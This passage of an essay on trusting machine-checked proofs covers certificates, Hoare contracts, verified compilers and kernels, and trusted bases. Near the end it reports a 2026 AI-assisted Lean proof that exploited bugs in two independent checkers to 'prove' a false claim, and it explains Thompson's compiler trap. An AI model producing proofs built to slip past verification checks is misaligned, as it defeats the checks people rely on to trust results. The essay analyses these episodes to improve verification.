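The result has a partial explanation. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. But

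5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so neither colour is available for 7,825. Why those four numbers must have those colours is a question that only the enormous proof answers, and Heule and his colleagues describe proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

Checking the proof took about 16,000 hours of processor time, compared with 35,000 to find it, so checking saved less time here than it does with factors. Because the full proof was too big to share, Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that others can use to regenerate it, which takes another 13,000 hours. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes regenerating the proof and running it through a checker whose own code had been formally proved correct. This check took 2,608 days of processor time, five times as long as the solving, but never used more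 than 67 megabytes of memory. The benefit of checking was that people could trust a much simpler program instead of a complicated solver tuned by hand for this problem.

According to Johndrow, in *From Proof to Program*, Heule says that such tools also verify everyday hardware and software.

### Questioning an untrusted source

A checker can sometimes do without a certificate by running the program it is checking on other inputs. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of such checkers, which also make random choices. The checker should almost certainly accept an answer if the program is right on every input, and almost certainly reject a wrong answer. If the answer is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject it.

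One example is a program that decides whether two graphs, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program answers yes, a checker can ask it further questions to work out how the labels match, then compare the graphs line by line. If the program answers no, the checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen graph, and asks the program whether the result is the same as G apart from the labels.

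If G and H are different, a correct program will always answer yes when the coin flip selected G and no when it selected H. But if they are the same, a shuffled copy of G looks just like a shuffled copy of H, so the program has only a 50% chance of matching the coin flip in each round. The probability that a wrong "no" survives 20 rounds is again less than one in a million.

The same method works against an opponent with unlimited computing power who is trying to deceive the checker. Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof* and the opponent the *prover*. Around 1990 they found that interactive proofs can settle a very wide range of questions. For example, a checker with modest computing power could become almost certain that the first player can force a win in a complicated board game of limited length, even though the prover might need an astronomical amount of time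 to work out its replies.

An interactive proof is less useful than a certificate for convincing other people. Anyone can check the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, but a record of the questions about G and H won't convince someone who suspects that the prover knew the coin tosses. The doubter would have to toss her own coins and question the prover again.

In computing theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain kind in one step. Theorists use oracles to study what else a computer could do if it had those answers. They assume the answers are correct, so they don't need to ask whether to trust an oracle. McConnell and colleagues describe Blum and Kannan's checkers as "oracle machines" because they consult the program being checked as a theoretical machine consults an oracle. Unlike an oracle, the program may be wrong, and the checker has to determine whether it is.

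The questions about shuffled graphs are a better test than Croesus's question about his cooking, because a program cannot keep answering them correctly if its original answer was wrong. The program may be as opaque as the oracle at Delphi, but a user who can check its answers this way doesn't have to take them on trust.

### Questions without certificates

Nobody knows what a forecaster could add to "there is a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow" that would let someone confirm it today. Another program could check that the forecasting model had solved its equations correctly, but the equations might still describe the atmosphere badly. People can also write a checker only for a rigorously defined problem, as McConnell and colleagues note, so they could not write one for Weizenbaum's case of ranking villages as targets. Mehlhorn and Näher found that writing checkers exposed hidden assumptions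 in their own specifications, such as one program's assumption that no point in a graph was isolated.

Precise questions can lack a good certificate too. Suppose someone wants to split a road network in two by closing a set of roads with the smallest possible total capacity. It is easy to check that a proposed set splits the network, but hard to check that no set with less capacity would. In 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of no certificate for this. They did have one for the easier problem of separating two particular towns. If 50 cars an hour can travel from one town to the other, any set of roads that separates the towns must have capacity for at least 50 cars an hour, so a set with capacity for exactly 50 has the smallest capacity possible.

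A certificate also proves only one particular property of an answer. Cole's multiplication shows that 2⁶⁷ − 1 has two factors, but not that either factor is prime. The 65,536 tests show that Hillis's network sorts, but not that it is the shortest, and Green's is one step shorter. A program that was supposed to sort a list of names could return an empty list, which counts as sorted, so the checker must also confirm that no names are missing. The proof about Pythagorean triples shows only that a logical formula has no solution, so someone still has to confirm that the formula expresses the original problem. Heule and colleagues generated the formula with a program of only 19 lines so that people could check it by hand.

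Other certificates depend on an assumption about the input. To show that a name isn't in an alphabetical directory, a program can point to the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. This is convincing only if the whole directory is in order, and checking the order would take far longer than the search.

McConnell and colleagues prove that a program can supply a certificate for each answer if it always gives the same output for the same input and someone has a formal proof that it is correct. The certificate consists of the program's code, the proof, and a record of the run. They admit that this method is impractical, since people usually want certificates because they have no such proof.

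## How verified parts make a verified whole

A formal proof that a program is correct for every input would save its users from checking each answer. But a proof of a large program written in one piece would be at least as hard to follow as the program itself. Programmers instead divide the program into parts and prove something about each one. These proofs don't show that the whole program is correct unless the parts also fit together.

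A *contract* sets out what a part of a program may assume about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees in return. Suppose three things are true of a program:

1. Each part meets its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold.
2. Every assumption follows from the guarantees of other parts, or from facts about the outside world.
3. The guarantees together imply the specification of the whole program.

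If each part meets its contract and the contracts fit together, the whole program meets its specification, though this needs qualifying when parts depend on each other in a circle. Someone checking one part has to understand that part and its neighbours' contracts, but not the neighbours' code. A thousand people could each check one part without any of them understanding the whole program. Somebody still has to check that the contracts fit together, but contracts are usually much shorter than code.

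### Sorting a list and searching it

Tony Hoare gave this kind of reasoning its standard form in 1969, long before he asked how software had become so reliable. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare introduced a notation that people now write as

{P} S {Q}.

It means that if condition P is true before program S runs, and S finishes, then condition Q will be true afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is true, because the program adds one to x. Hoare's *rule of composition* covers two programs that run one after the other:

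if {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q}, then {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}.

Here S₁ guarantees R and S₂ assumes it. A companion rule allows S₁ to guarantee more than S₂ needs.

Suppose a program has to report whether a number x appears in an unsorted list A₀. It copies the list to A, sorts A, and then searches it. The two routines have these contracts:

- {A = A₀} Sort {A is in increasing order and has exactly the items of A₀}
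- {A is in increasing order} Search {the answer is "yes" if x is in A and "no" otherwise, and A has not changed}

Search is a *binary search*, which looks at the middle item and discards the half of the list that cannot contain x. In the list 1, 4, 9, 12, 20, 31, 45, a search for 31 starts at 12. Since 12 is too small, everything to its left is too, so the search moves to the right half, where the middle item is 31. A list of a million items needs at most 20 such steps. But the method can fail on a list that is out of order. In the list 31, 4, 45, 12, 1, 20, 9, a search for 1 starts at 12, goes left to 4, goes left again to 31, and wrongly reports that 1 is missing.

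Proving that the two routines work together takes three steps. Sort leaves the list A in order, as Search requires. Search therefore gives the right answer about A. Since A has the same items as A₀, the answer is also right about A₀.

This proof doesn't depend on how Sort works, but it does depend on every clause of the contracts. If Sort did not have to keep the same items, it could return an empty list. If Search were allowed to change the list, it could empty it and then correctly answer "no".

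Hoare pointed out that a programmer can always replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same contract. To sort lists of 16 numbers, for example, the programmer could substitute the sorting network that Hillis evolved, even if its steps are puzzling. Weizenbaum had complained that no one could safely change systems that no one understood. Contracts show which changes to such a system are safe, even though they don't make it understandable.

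Hoare's notation doesn't guarantee that a program will finish. A Sort that ran forever would satisfy its contract, so someone has to prove separately that it stops.

### Theorems used by their statements

Mathematicians combine theorems in much the same way. A theorem's hypotheses are its assumptions and its conclusion is its guarantee. Hales gives the example of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which anyone writing a proof in Lean can cite from Mathlib without proving it again. For two lists of three numbers, it states that

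(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃)² ≤ (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²).

Someone can prove that (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)² ≤ 3(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) by setting every b to 1 in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃)² ≤ (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²). She doesn't have to know which of the inequality's many proofs Mathlib contains, and her result still holds if a contributor replaces that proof with a shorter one.

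A library of theorems is safer than an ordinary program in one respect. Lean accepts the use of a theorem only if its hypotheses have been proved, whereas in most programming languages someone can run Search on an unsorted list and get a wrong answer without warning. Definitions need more care than theorems, because changing a definition can change what later results mean, while changing a proof does not. To know what a theorem states, a reader therefore has to read the definitions it uses.

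### Parts that run at the same time

Sort finishes before Search begins, but the parts of many systems run at the same time and keep affecting each other. For these systems, engineers use *assume-guarantee* reasoning, in which each part's contract covers the whole time it is running. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) writes such a contract as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ C ⟨⟨G⟩⟩. At every step, the component C may assume A and must guarantee G.

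Abadi and Lamport, in *Composing Specifications*, explain why combining such contracts is subtle. A component has to behave correctly only while its environment does, but each component is part of the others' environments, so a careless argument can be circular.

Suppose one part of a program keeps copying y into x, while another keeps copying x into y, and both numbers start at 0. The first part can guarantee that x will eventually become 1 if y does, and the second can guarantee that y will eventually become 1 if x does. Both numbers stay at 0 forever, so we can't conclude that they will become 1 just because each part's assumption matches the other's guarantee.

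Yet a very similar argument is valid. The first part also guarantees that x stays at 0 as long as y has, and the second guarantees the same about y. Both numbers start at 0. If both have been 0 up to some step, neither can change at the next one, so they stay at 0 at every step. This works because a guarantee that something will *never* happen can only be broken at a particular step, and one can show that no step is the first to break it. If the guarantee is that something will *eventually* happen, no particular step breaks it, because the thing could still happen later. Computer scientists call the first kind of guarantee a *safety* property and the second a *liveness* property.

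In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport built this step-by-step argument into the contract. They had earlier written contracts in the form "if the environment meets assumption E, the system meets guarantee M". Under that form, a pump controller could flood a tank on Monday and still satisfy its contract if a sensor failed on Tuesday, because E would then be false of the run as a whole. The new form requires M to remain true for at least one step longer than E does, so the controller would violate its contract by flooding the tank on Monday even if the sensor failed on Tuesday.

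Liveness properties need a different safeguard. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes a method by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli that uses well-founded induction. Roughly, the method puts the promises in an order with a bottom, and the proof of each may assume only those below it. The promises of the two copying parts cannot be ordered this way, since each would have to come below the other.

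### A verified compiler

Hoare predicted that once people had proved the correctness of a program, its compiler and the computer's hardware, only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence in the results. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program.

CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of the programming language C. Its developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove that if CompCert compiles a source program without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of the compiled code is one of the possible observable behaviours of the source program (CompCert, *Context and motivations*). A source program can have more than one possible behaviour because C sometimes leaves open the order in which a program does things. Observable behaviour includes a program's inputs and outputs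 and how it ends, but not how long it takes or how much memory it uses.

CompCert translates a program in stages, called passes, through a series of intermediate languages. The developers proved the theorem separately for each of 13 passes and then combined the proofs. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* why the proofs can be combined. If one pass turns a source program S into an intermediate program I with the same behaviour, and another turns I into compiled code C with the same behaviour, then C behaves like S. If S is also proved to meet a specification, then C meets that specification too.

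Leroy adds that a compiler pass doesn't need its own proof if a verified checker compares the pass's output with its input on every run and rejects any result it can't confirm.

The theorem allows CompCert to refuse to compile a program. Leroy notes that a compiler that refused every program would satisfy it but be useless. A comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* reports that later tests found unhandled cases that made CompCert stop with an internal error. These were defects, but they didn't contradict the theorem.

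About 90 percent of CompCert's algorithms have proofs. The unproved ones include some of the first steps, which prepare the source program, and the last steps, which assemble and link the final code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) inadvertently tested how much it matters whether a part is proved. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code from valid programs.

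CompCert also had bugs, but six of its wrong-code bugs were in the unverified early steps. One affected a function that should always return 1, because it tests whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The compiled function returned 0, presumably because CompCert treated −1 as a very large positive number. Two further bugs came from CompCert's description of the processor, which left out the limit on a 16-bit field. The compiler therefore produced instructions with numbers too large for the field, which the assembler caught.

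Yang and colleagues designed Csmith mainly to look for bugs in compilers' middle passes, and they found such bugs in every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and its newest version was the only compiler in which they could not find any wrong-code errors. That result alone would be ordinary testing evidence. But the failures they did find in CompCert were all in parts that had not been proved correct, which is strong evidence that the proofs prevented bugs in the rest.

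*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists the places where errors could still get in, from the formal descriptions of C and the machine's language to the way CompCert calls outside algorithms.

### A verified operating-system kernel

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what each program can do with the computer's memory and devices. Its developers proved that its C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. For some versions they also proved that the machine code matches the C code, and that one application cannot change another's data without authorization or learn its secrets. These guarantees matter to everything that runs on the kernel. An engineer who is verifying a medical pump's control program can assume that a faulty display program on the same computer won't overwrite its data.

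seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers did not prove. They assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct (in the version for ARM processors), and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have left the kernel in a proper initial state. They also assume that no device writes directly into the kernel's memory, as some devices can. The original paper on the proof, *seL4*, included the compiler among its assumptions. For some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, so anyone using those versions no longer has to trust the compiler.

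The developers of seL4 report that nobody has found a functional defect in its verified code, about 10,000 lines, since they completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. The errors found in CompCert were also in its unverified parts.

Users can also lose the guarantees by misconfiguring the system. For example, the proof that one component cannot alter another's data assumes that nobody has given the first component permission to do so. The developers also proved only what they wrote down, which, as Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* notes, is "not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

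### Does good structure remove opacity?

The philosopher Julian Newman argued in 2015 that opacity in large software is a sign that programmers have failed to follow sound engineering practice. If they divide a program into parts that people can survey, he argued, they will make fewer errors and find the rest more easily. He cited research on a commercial system in which faults spanning several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as faults within one component. Climate scientists sometimes say they cannot trace a model's errors to particular assumptions. Newman attributed this to the way they had patched their models together, and thought complex models could avoid the problem.

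Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates its own opacity. Programmers deliberately hide the internal details of one part from people who work on another, a practice known as *information hiding*. A programmer who follows this practice may be unable to relate her program to what physically happens in the machine.

On Humphreys's definition, Search is opaque to its author, because she doesn't know how Sort works and Sort's steps affect whether the final answer is right. But Newman is right that this opacity is harmless. Someone else can survey those steps, and if the program gives a wrong answer, the contracts help to show which part is at fault.

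Neither side's position gives a reason to believe that Sort does what its contract specifies. Good structure makes clear what people would have to prove about each part, but someone still has to prove it or find other evidence. Once someone has, the programmer who wrote Search can have good grounds for relying on Sort even though she doesn't understand how it works.

### Assumptions that did not hold

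The 16-bit conversion that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket had a precondition, written P in Hoare's notation, that the number lay between −32,768 and 32,767. Engineers had protected some of the conversions in the guidance software against numbers that were too large, but they left this one unprotected because their analysis of Ariane 4's flight path suggested it was safe. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity faster, and the number went out of range. A backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way.

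Durán writes that formal verification would have detected the error. That is true if the verifiers had used Ariane 5's flight path. A proof that assumed Ariane 4's flight path would still have been valid after the code was moved to Ariane 5, but it would not have revealed the error. Newman's advice would not have been enough either, because the code was already a fairly self-contained part, and engineers could not have moved it to a new rocket otherwise.

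Sometimes nobody realizes that a contract has an assumption. To find the middle of a range of positions in a list, a typical binary search calculates

middle = (low + high) / 2,

rounding down. In the 1980s, Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* included a version with an argument that it was correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written a binary search for the standard library of the programming language Java, reported that the same calculation had been causing an error there for about nine years before anyone noticed.

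The proof was about whole numbers of any size, but Java's usual integers stop at 2,147,483,647. In a list of 1.5 billion items, a search that moves into the upper half adds 750,000,000 and 1,499,999,999. The sum is too large, so it wraps around to −2,044,967,297, and the program tries to look at an item in a negative position. Few people had lists that long when Bentley wrote his book.

Hoare had described this danger in 1969, using an imaginary computer whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. He considered three things that it could do when a sum is too large. If low is 2 and high is 3, the middle should be 2, but none of the three gives that result:

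| What the computer does with a sum above 3 | 2 + 3 | Calculated middle |
|---|---|---|
| Stops without a result | None | None |
| Uses the largest number it has | 3 | 1 |
| Starts again from 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hoare proposed proving programs from rules that hold on every machine, or listing any machine-specific rule among the program's preconditions. Programmers can avoid integer overflow in binary search by calculating the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2, which never produces a number larger than high.

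Machine checking doesn't reveal a false assumption built into the model of a program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents write Lean models of parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, and prove theorems about them. In one model, requests for memory always succeeded, so Lean accepted a theorem that was true of the model but false of Python. Andrews and Zhang discovered this because they also tested each accepted statement against the real program. Proof and testing work well together here because a tester who doesn't have to look for errors in the reasoning can concentrate on the assumptions.

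### Bugs at the boundaries

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for errors. Each runs on several computers that must keep their copies of some data consistent, even when messages arrive late. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are hard to get right, and the developers of all three systems had verified theirs.

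The researchers spent more than eight months searching and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

| Where the bug was | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Code connecting the verified parts to the network and disk | 11 | A message that arrives in pieces crashes a server |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification allows the system to carry out a request twice |
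| Verification tools | 3 | A tool can accept an incorrect program |

Verdi's connecting code relied on each user request arriving in one piece. The network sometimes delivered only part of a request, and the server crashed when it tried to read the fragment.

Chapar's developers proved correctly that, on a reliable network, users of its protocol would never see an effect without its cause. But they had connected the protocol to a network that can lose or duplicate messages. Suppose Alice stores the word "nothing" and then replaces it with "question". Bob sees the question and stores "answer". If the network delivers Alice's first message again, the server replaces "question" with "nothing", and Carol sees Bob's answer but not the question.

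The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools came to only a few hundred lines in a typical system, a tiny fraction of what the proofs depended on. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They caution that three systems are a small sample and that they did not look for errors in the operating systems or hardware. Even so, they found many protocol errors among known bugs in mature, unverified systems. Verification seems to have removed the errors that people find hardest to avoid, leaving mostly ones that are easier to test for.

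### Time and secrets

Some properties of a system do not follow from the same properties of its parts. Suppose two programs each have to respond within 10 milliseconds, and each needs 6 milliseconds of processor time. Either one can meet its deadline alone. If they share a processor and both start at once, they need 12 milliseconds in total, so at least one will be late. The contracts left out the assumption that each program has the processor to itself. Engineers can fix this by giving each program a time budget and adding up the budgets, which would show that this pair needs more time than is available.

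Secrecy is harder to verify part by part, because two parts that each keep a secret can reveal it together. Suppose a secret PIN contains the digit 7. One part of a system picks a random digit, say 5, and publishes it. Another part adds the 5 to the 7 and publishes the last digit of the sum, 2. Someone who sees only the 5 or only the 2 learns nothing about the PIN, because the random digit was equally likely to be any digit. But someone who sees both can work out that the secret digit is 7.

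A program can also reveal a secret while doing only what its specification permits. If the specification allows it to print any digit, it can print the secret one. Proving that the program meets this specification therefore doesn't show that it keeps the secret. To show that, one has to compare what an observer would see for different values of the secret.

The time a program takes can also reveal a secret. For example, a program might check an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stop at the first wrong one. Its answers are always correct, but an attacker who measures how long it takes can tell how many letters were right. If the password uses only lower-case letters, the attacker can find it in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to about 209 billion.

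A careful programmer can write code that takes the same time to check every guess at a secret. CompCert's theorem doesn't guarantee that the compiled code will also do so, because the theorem covers only observable behaviour, which doesn't include running time. seL4's proof of confidentiality leaves out timing as well. Protection against an attacker who measures running time therefore has to come from something other than these two proofs.

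### Certain parts and probable parts

Hoare's rule of composition works for any number of parts. If a thousand parts all meet their contracts and the contracts fit together, the whole is correct, with no loss of certainty. But if people have only good evidence that each part is correct, their small doubts about the parts can add up to a large doubt about the whole.

Suppose a program has 1,000 parts, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong cannot be more than the sum of the separate chances:

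1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10.

Suppose a program has 1,000 parts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one part is wrong is at most 10 percent, and it reaches 10 percent only if no two parts are ever wrong together. If the errors are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If the parts are always wrong together, because they all depend on the same mistake, it is 1 in 10,000. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to get the chance for each part down to 1 in 10 million to be sure that the chance for the whole program is no more than 1 in 10,000.

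Philosophers call a version of this problem the preface paradox. A writer who has checked every sentence of a long book has good reason to believe each one, yet she sensibly admits in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. Likewise, someone can have good grounds for trusting each part of a program but much weaker grounds for trusting the whole.

If each of the roughly 533,000 helper lemmas in the Fermat proof had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, about 53 would be false on average, and the chance that all were true would be practically zero. Mathematicians can trust the proof because the same software checked every lemma, so their doubts about the lemmas are not independent. The main doubt is whether that software works, and this doubt grows little, if at all, as the number of lemmas increases. However, a single fault in the software could affect every lemma.

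## What the checking itself rests on

One program checked all of the Fermat proof's half a million helper lemmas. If mathematicians need a checker because nobody can follow the proof, they also need a reason to trust the checker. They could prove the checker correct, but then another program would have to check that proof, and a sceptic could doubt that program too. Unless this regress stops somewhere reasonable, people who rely on machine-checked proofs are still trusting a program without good reason.

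The *trusted base* of a verification is everything that must work correctly for its result to be reliable, and the standard approach is to keep it as small as possible. Most of the code in a proof assistant helps users find proofs, and it can stay outside the trusted base even if it has many bugs. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. A bug elsewhere may stop a user from finding a proof, but no false theorem will pass if the kernel rejects every invalid step.

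### Reading the checker instead of the proof

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines being given computer files described as a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He says a machine can check whether the files contain a valid derivation in a particular logic, but only a person can judge whether the final formula means what the proof's author claims.

Pollack proposes reading the checker as a way to trust the machine's answer. A simple checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a stated rule and doesn't search for anything, so its code can be short enough to read as carefully as a proof in a journal. A reader who understands the code and believes it applies the rules correctly has a reason to believe any derivation it accepts.

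Reading a proof checker instead of the proofs it has checked saves work only if the checker is shorter. Pollack recalls J Moore remarking that, for years, anyone who wanted to believe everything the theorem prover NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program was longer than the proofs put together. The proofs of 2026 run to millions of lines, so reading a checker's kernel is now far quicker than reading them.

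Pollack was partly answering a 1979 article by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis. They had argued that an ordinary theorem gains credibility gradually as mathematicians read and use it, but that people could only believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack replied that mathematicians could recheck such a proof with other checkers, including ones that experts had read and that had handled many earlier proofs.

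### Two ways to build a kernel

Robin Milner developed one design for a proof checker in the 1970s, along with the programming language ML. ML lets a programmer define an *abstract type*, a kind of data that only certain functions can create. Milner made "theorem" an abstract type and wrote one function for each rule of inference, such as a function that takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A user can write thousands of lines of clumsy code to search for a proof, but any theorem it produces must have come from these functions, because ML rejects a program that tries to make one in any other way.

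In the other design, which Lean uses, the proof assistant writes out the complete proof as data and the kernel checks it. Other programs can then recheck this stored proof, called a certificate, which can be enormous.

Milner's design doesn't need a stored proof, since the program can discard the steps once it has derived a theorem. But its trusted base includes ML as well as the kernel. Pollack points out that the guarantee depends on properties of ML's definition, which he thought might be too complicated to study fully. He suggested combining the two designs by using Milner's method to write a small checker for stored proofs.

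### Below the kernel

A kernel depends on a compiler, a processor and a *runtime*, which manages the kernel's memory and arithmetic while it runs. Any of these can fail. Pollack thought a bug in these layers was unlikely to make a checker accept a false proof, and he found it "incredible" that independent systems would make the same mistake. He worried more about the checker's own code, because a bug there would be present on every system that runs the checker.

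But other software can still mislead a reader. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot in which Lean displays blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The bug was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel. Researchers at the security company came across it while trying out a new way of reviewing code with GPT-5.6, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

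Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a more worrying possibility in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It has three steps:

1. Change a compiler's source code so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles Unix's login program.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both of these changes.
3. Compile the altered source, then delete both changes from it.

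The source code is now clean, but the compiler still contains the trap and passes it on to every new compiler built with it. A similar trap could recognize the code of a proof checker and make it accept one particular false theorem. Pollack's reader would find nothing wrong with the checker's code. The argument applies directly to Lean, because its developers write it in Lean itself (Lean 2026, slides), so each new version needs an earlier one to compile it.

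David A. Wheeler developed an answer in the 2000s called *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose someone suspects a compiler C, has its source code s, and can get an unrelated compiler T. She compiles s with T to get a new compiler, C₁. C₁'s machine code will differ from C's, because T translates differently, but C₁ should behave as s specifies. She then compiles s again with C₁ to get C₂. If C was faithfully compiled from s, then C and C₂ both come from compiling s with a compiler that behaves as s specifies, so they should be identical, bit for bit. If C contains Thompson's trap, they will differ, unless T contains a trap for s as well.

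T can be slow and have other faults, as long as it compiles s correctly. The method also requires the compiler to produce the same output every time. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in a 1988 article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, that no proof covers a physical machine. Mathematics can establish what an abstract machine would do, but only experience can show that a physical one behaves the same way. Several computer scientists responded angrily, though Hoare had conceded the same point about electronics in 1969.

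Fetzer was right about this, but it matters less for checking proofs than he suggests. If a passing electrical fault had a one-in-a-million chance of making a checker accept a false proof, the chance of this happening on two separate machines would be about one in a trillion. This calculation assumes that the faults are independent, which is reasonable for passing faults but for few other errors. A design fault, such as the one in the Pentium's division table, affects every copy of a chip, so guarding against it requires repeating the check on a different kind of processor.

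Pollack agrees that machine-checked mathematics depends on knowledge of the physical world, and thinks this makes it fundamentally different from ordinary mathematics. A person reading a proof also assumes that her memory works, but he argues that her belief doesn't depend on a scientific theory of how memory works. This seems to understate how much she relies on empirical knowledge. She knows from experience that she makes more slips when she is tired, so she should trust her reading less then.

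### The false disproof of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained none of the placeholders that Lean allows for missing steps, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker Chris Bailey had written separately in the programming language Rust.

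The disproof was invalid. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true. Anything follows from False, so the same trick could have "proved" any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel's bug concerned *nested inductive types*, which are definitions such as "a tree is a point with a list of smaller trees attached". The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. Part of the original could disappear in the translation, and the kernel never checked that part. Lean's ordinary front end does check it, so only a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel could exploit the gap.

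Nanoda checked the part that the kernel missed, but an old version of it failed to check something else. Kumar's proof was constructed so that this version would accept the expression the kernel never examined. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and its developers had fixed it, about a week before anyone reported the kernel's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that AI models had simply become good enough to find such bugs. Lean's release notes (2026) describe another kernel bug, fixed on 22 July, that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

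De Moura concludes that the kernel's bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. He also argues that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each program. Lean's notes on the fix (2026) advise anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

That defence is only partly convincing. Two programs with unrelated bugs are unlikely to accept the same faulty proof by accident, but someone who knows of a bug in each can look for a proof that exploits both. Kumar's proof was designed to reach both bugs. Independent checkers therefore protect much better against honest mistakes than against deception, though they make deception harder too.

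The episode is also evidence against relying on reading alone. Mario Carneiro's checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it closely followed the official code in handling these definitions. Translating code requires reading it carefully, yet doing so did not reveal the mistake. De Moura expects that finishing lean4lean's proof of correctness would have exposed it.

### Large kernels and spare cars

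Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew harsher conclusions five days after Kumar published the disproof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argued that Milner's design had made stored proofs unnecessary half a century earlier. He compared keeping them to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

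Better evidence for using a second checker came two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda, the second checker, caught every mistake the model found. Paulson was writing about errors in actual use, and these came from a deliberate search, so they do not quite contradict him. But they show that nanoda would have stopped several false proofs that the kernel would have accepted.

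A stored proof can also be checked without running any code its author wrote, which matters when nobody trusts the author. A proof in Milner's style is a program, so rechecking it means running the author's code. Some people suggested preventing another Collatz episode by restricting what such code can do in Lean. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also alter Lean's compiled files or the computer's memory. He wants the kernel to run separately and reject bad definitions from any source, which stored proofs make possible.

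Paulson's complaint about the size of kernels is harder to answer. He notes that set theory and simple type theory, which is the logic behind Isabelle and the HOL systems, start from very few assumptions. Their users construct inductive definitions and recursive functions from these assumptions, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot introduce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles inductive definitions itself, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or "the ultimate", Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

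Breitner (2026) has since shown that much of this construction is possible for Lean. *Riemann con leche* describes a tool that builds any inductive definition in Lean from five basic types and proves that the result obeys the expected rules. Breitner considers the theory of nested types plausible and attributes the difficulty to the complicated bookkeeping needed to implement it. This supports Paulson's point, since complicated bookkeeping is a good reason to keep something out of the trusted base.

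### A checker with its own proof

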